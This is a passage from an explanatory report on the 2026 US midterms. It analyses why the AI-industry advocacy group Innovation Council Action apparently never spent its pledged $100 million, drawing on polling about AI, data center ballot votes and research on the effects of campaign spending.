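Both results suggest that money matters most where voters know the candidates least and can't rely on party labels, and that it has little effect when the other side spends just as much or everyone already has an opinion.

Ohio's Senate race was close to the worst case for political ad spending. Crypto groups spent more than $64 million to defeat Sherrod Brown, who had already represented the state in the Senate for 18 years. Brown won, although White notes that the industry had never spent so much on one race. Voters could learn very little new from ads about someone so familiar, and Democrats were having an excellent year.

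The research suggests that money from a group with Innovation Council Action's aims would matter most in Republican primaries, especially for open House seats, and in races for state office. State legislatures also wrote most of the AI laws the group disliked.

### What voters thought about AI

The polling organization AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026 and asked whether AI in the United States was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace. According to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026), 64% answered "too fast" and 8% "too slow", with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points.

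| Question | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI development | Too fast, all adults | 64% |
| | Too fast, Democrats | 76% |
| | Too fast, Republicans | 54% |
| Trump's handling of AI | Approve | 31% |
| Party trusted to handle AI better | Democrats | 23% |
| | Republicans | 21% |
| | Neither | 39% |

Respondents also rated the importance of several goals for the government's approach to AI. About eight in ten said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. About half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), which carried the Associated Press story on the poll.

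Questions like these tend to exaggerate support for regulation. It is easy to call human control important, and the pollsters did not ask people to choose between stricter rules and cheaper products or faster growth. The question about pace is a little more informative because "about right" was an easy answer for anyone without strong feelings, and only 27% chose it.

Other surveys in 2026 had similar results, including the Quinnipiac poll published the day after the group's launch. Rouhandeh cites a CNN poll from September in which more than 75% of respondents had fears or concerns about the growth of AI, and reports that seven in ten Americans oppose building data centers where they live.

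People also voted directly on data centers in November, rejecting them in 40 of 41 ballot measures, as Stan reported. That is stronger evidence than a poll because the votes had consequences. But opponents had probably already organized in the places that held these votes, so national opinion may be less lopsided than 40 to 1.

A voter may oppose a local data center because of noise or a higher electricity bill, without supporting strict rules on AI models or even disagreeing with the White House's March recommendations. But a group known for defending AI would have had trouble explaining this distinction in a 30-second ad.

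It is also unclear how many people voted on the issue. Axios found in July that candidates weren't clearly winning or losing on AI alone. The AP-NORC results on trust help explain why. The largest group of respondents trusts neither party on AI, so people in that group who worry about it have no clear choice between the parties.

### Whether Republican voters shared the group's position

Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that growing the economy and competing with countries like China were highly important. The race with China had been Innovation Council Action's most consistent theme since its launch. Republicans and Democrats gave similar answers about innovation.

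Republicans were less comfortable with the speed of AI development. 54% thought it was too fast, but the margin of error for Republicans alone is wider than for the whole sample, so "about half" is a safer description. Republicans also largely agreed with Democrats on the importance of human control and protecting workers. Many of the Republicans the group planned to oppose could therefore have cited support among their own party's voters.

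None of these questions was about preemption. A Republican who thinks AI is moving too fast may still prefer one federal standard to 50 state ones, or may want Florida and Utah to write their own laws. Representative Byron Donalds apparently thought that favoring state laws was safe in a Republican primary for governor.

Republican politicians were more enthusiastic about the industry than their voters were, at least on data centers. *Newsweek* scored members of Congress from one (skeptics) to five (boosters). Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centers and Democrats 1.97. If seven in ten Americans oppose a data center near them, many Republican voters must be among them.

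All this would have affected how the group campaigned more than whether it could campaign. In a Republican primary, it could have talked about Trump and China, as Leading the Future did for Gober. Attack ads would have been riskier, because a Republican accused of wanting AI rules could have admitted it and probably lost few votes.

### What another $100 million might have done

The pledge was about twice what the two main networks together spent on primaries, and more than all AI super PACs spent on House and Senate races over the whole election cycle. It was also about ten times what Leading the Future spent on the general election. But it was about 2.5% of the more than $4 billion that all sides spent on House and Senate advertising.

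In the general election, $100 million would have paid for about 20 campaigns the size of the one for Graham, but it could not have saved the Republican majority in the House. If Democrats won 258 seats, Republicans would have needed to win 41 of those to keep control, and $100 million divided among 41 races is $2.4 million each. Graham had twice as much AI money and lost. The money might have changed the result in a few very close races, but Democrats would still have controlled both chambers.

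The money would have gone much further in primaries, which were Budowich's group's best chance, if it had any, to change votes in Congress. At $372,000 each, $100 million would pay for more than 260 campaigns like Gober's, more than one for every House district that Republicans held. Most incumbents would not have needed the group's help or feared its opposition. But a handful of Republicans who opposed preemption could each have faced several million dollars of attack ads from Trump's allies in a low-turnout race, where ads work relatively well.

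More money would also have been hard to use. Leading the Future finished the year with $20 million unspent, and it seems to have run out of races in which it thought spending would help. Crypto groups kept some money back too. *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026) put their war chest at roughly $260 million.

### Why the group may have stayed out

No one at Innovation Council Action has explained why it did not spend, and every explanation is at least partly conjecture.

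One possibility is that the cause had become too unpopular. Good evidence shows that it was unpopular, and Sledge plausibly argues that this led Leading the Future to hold back in the autumn, but no direct evidence shows that it influenced Budowich's group. The timing also weakens this explanation, because AI networks were still spending heavily on primaries in the spring, when Transformer found no spending by the group. An unpopular cause also does not prevent a group from running ads about something else.

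The idea that the group planned to spend late was only a guess, though a reasonable one in June, when its spokesperson was still standing by the $100 million. Nobody reported that the group had reserved airtime, and three days after the election Hashim found no gifts from it to other committees. Heavy open campaigning late in the race would have appeared in FEC reports within a day. The group may have been saving its money to lobby the new Congress or for 2028, but the only evidence of that is one director's apparent work for Vance.

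It may also have raised too little money. This is also conjecture, since nobody outside the group has seen its accounts, but it fits more of the facts than any other explanation. The group never said how much it had raised, and the super PAC that shared its website closed without ever holding any money. Its most likely donors had already given tens of millions to Leading the Future and MAGA Inc., and they could see that Leading the Future had money to spare. But wealthy people in technology were clearly willing to fund politics in 2026, and the group's board was very well connected to them.

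The best-documented explanation is that the group preferred lobbying and publicity. It registered a lobbyist in late October, sponsored a policy event in August and employed a policy adviser who wrote articles. But an organization that couldn't afford a television campaign would have done much the same, so these facts don't show that the group chose this work over elections. A preference for lobbying also fits badly with the expectation that the group would set up a super PAC.

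A shortage of money seems the most likely main reason, and donors' doubts about the cause may have made it worse as the year went on. That guess is wrong if the 2026 tax return shows tens of millions of dollars in the bank at the end of December.
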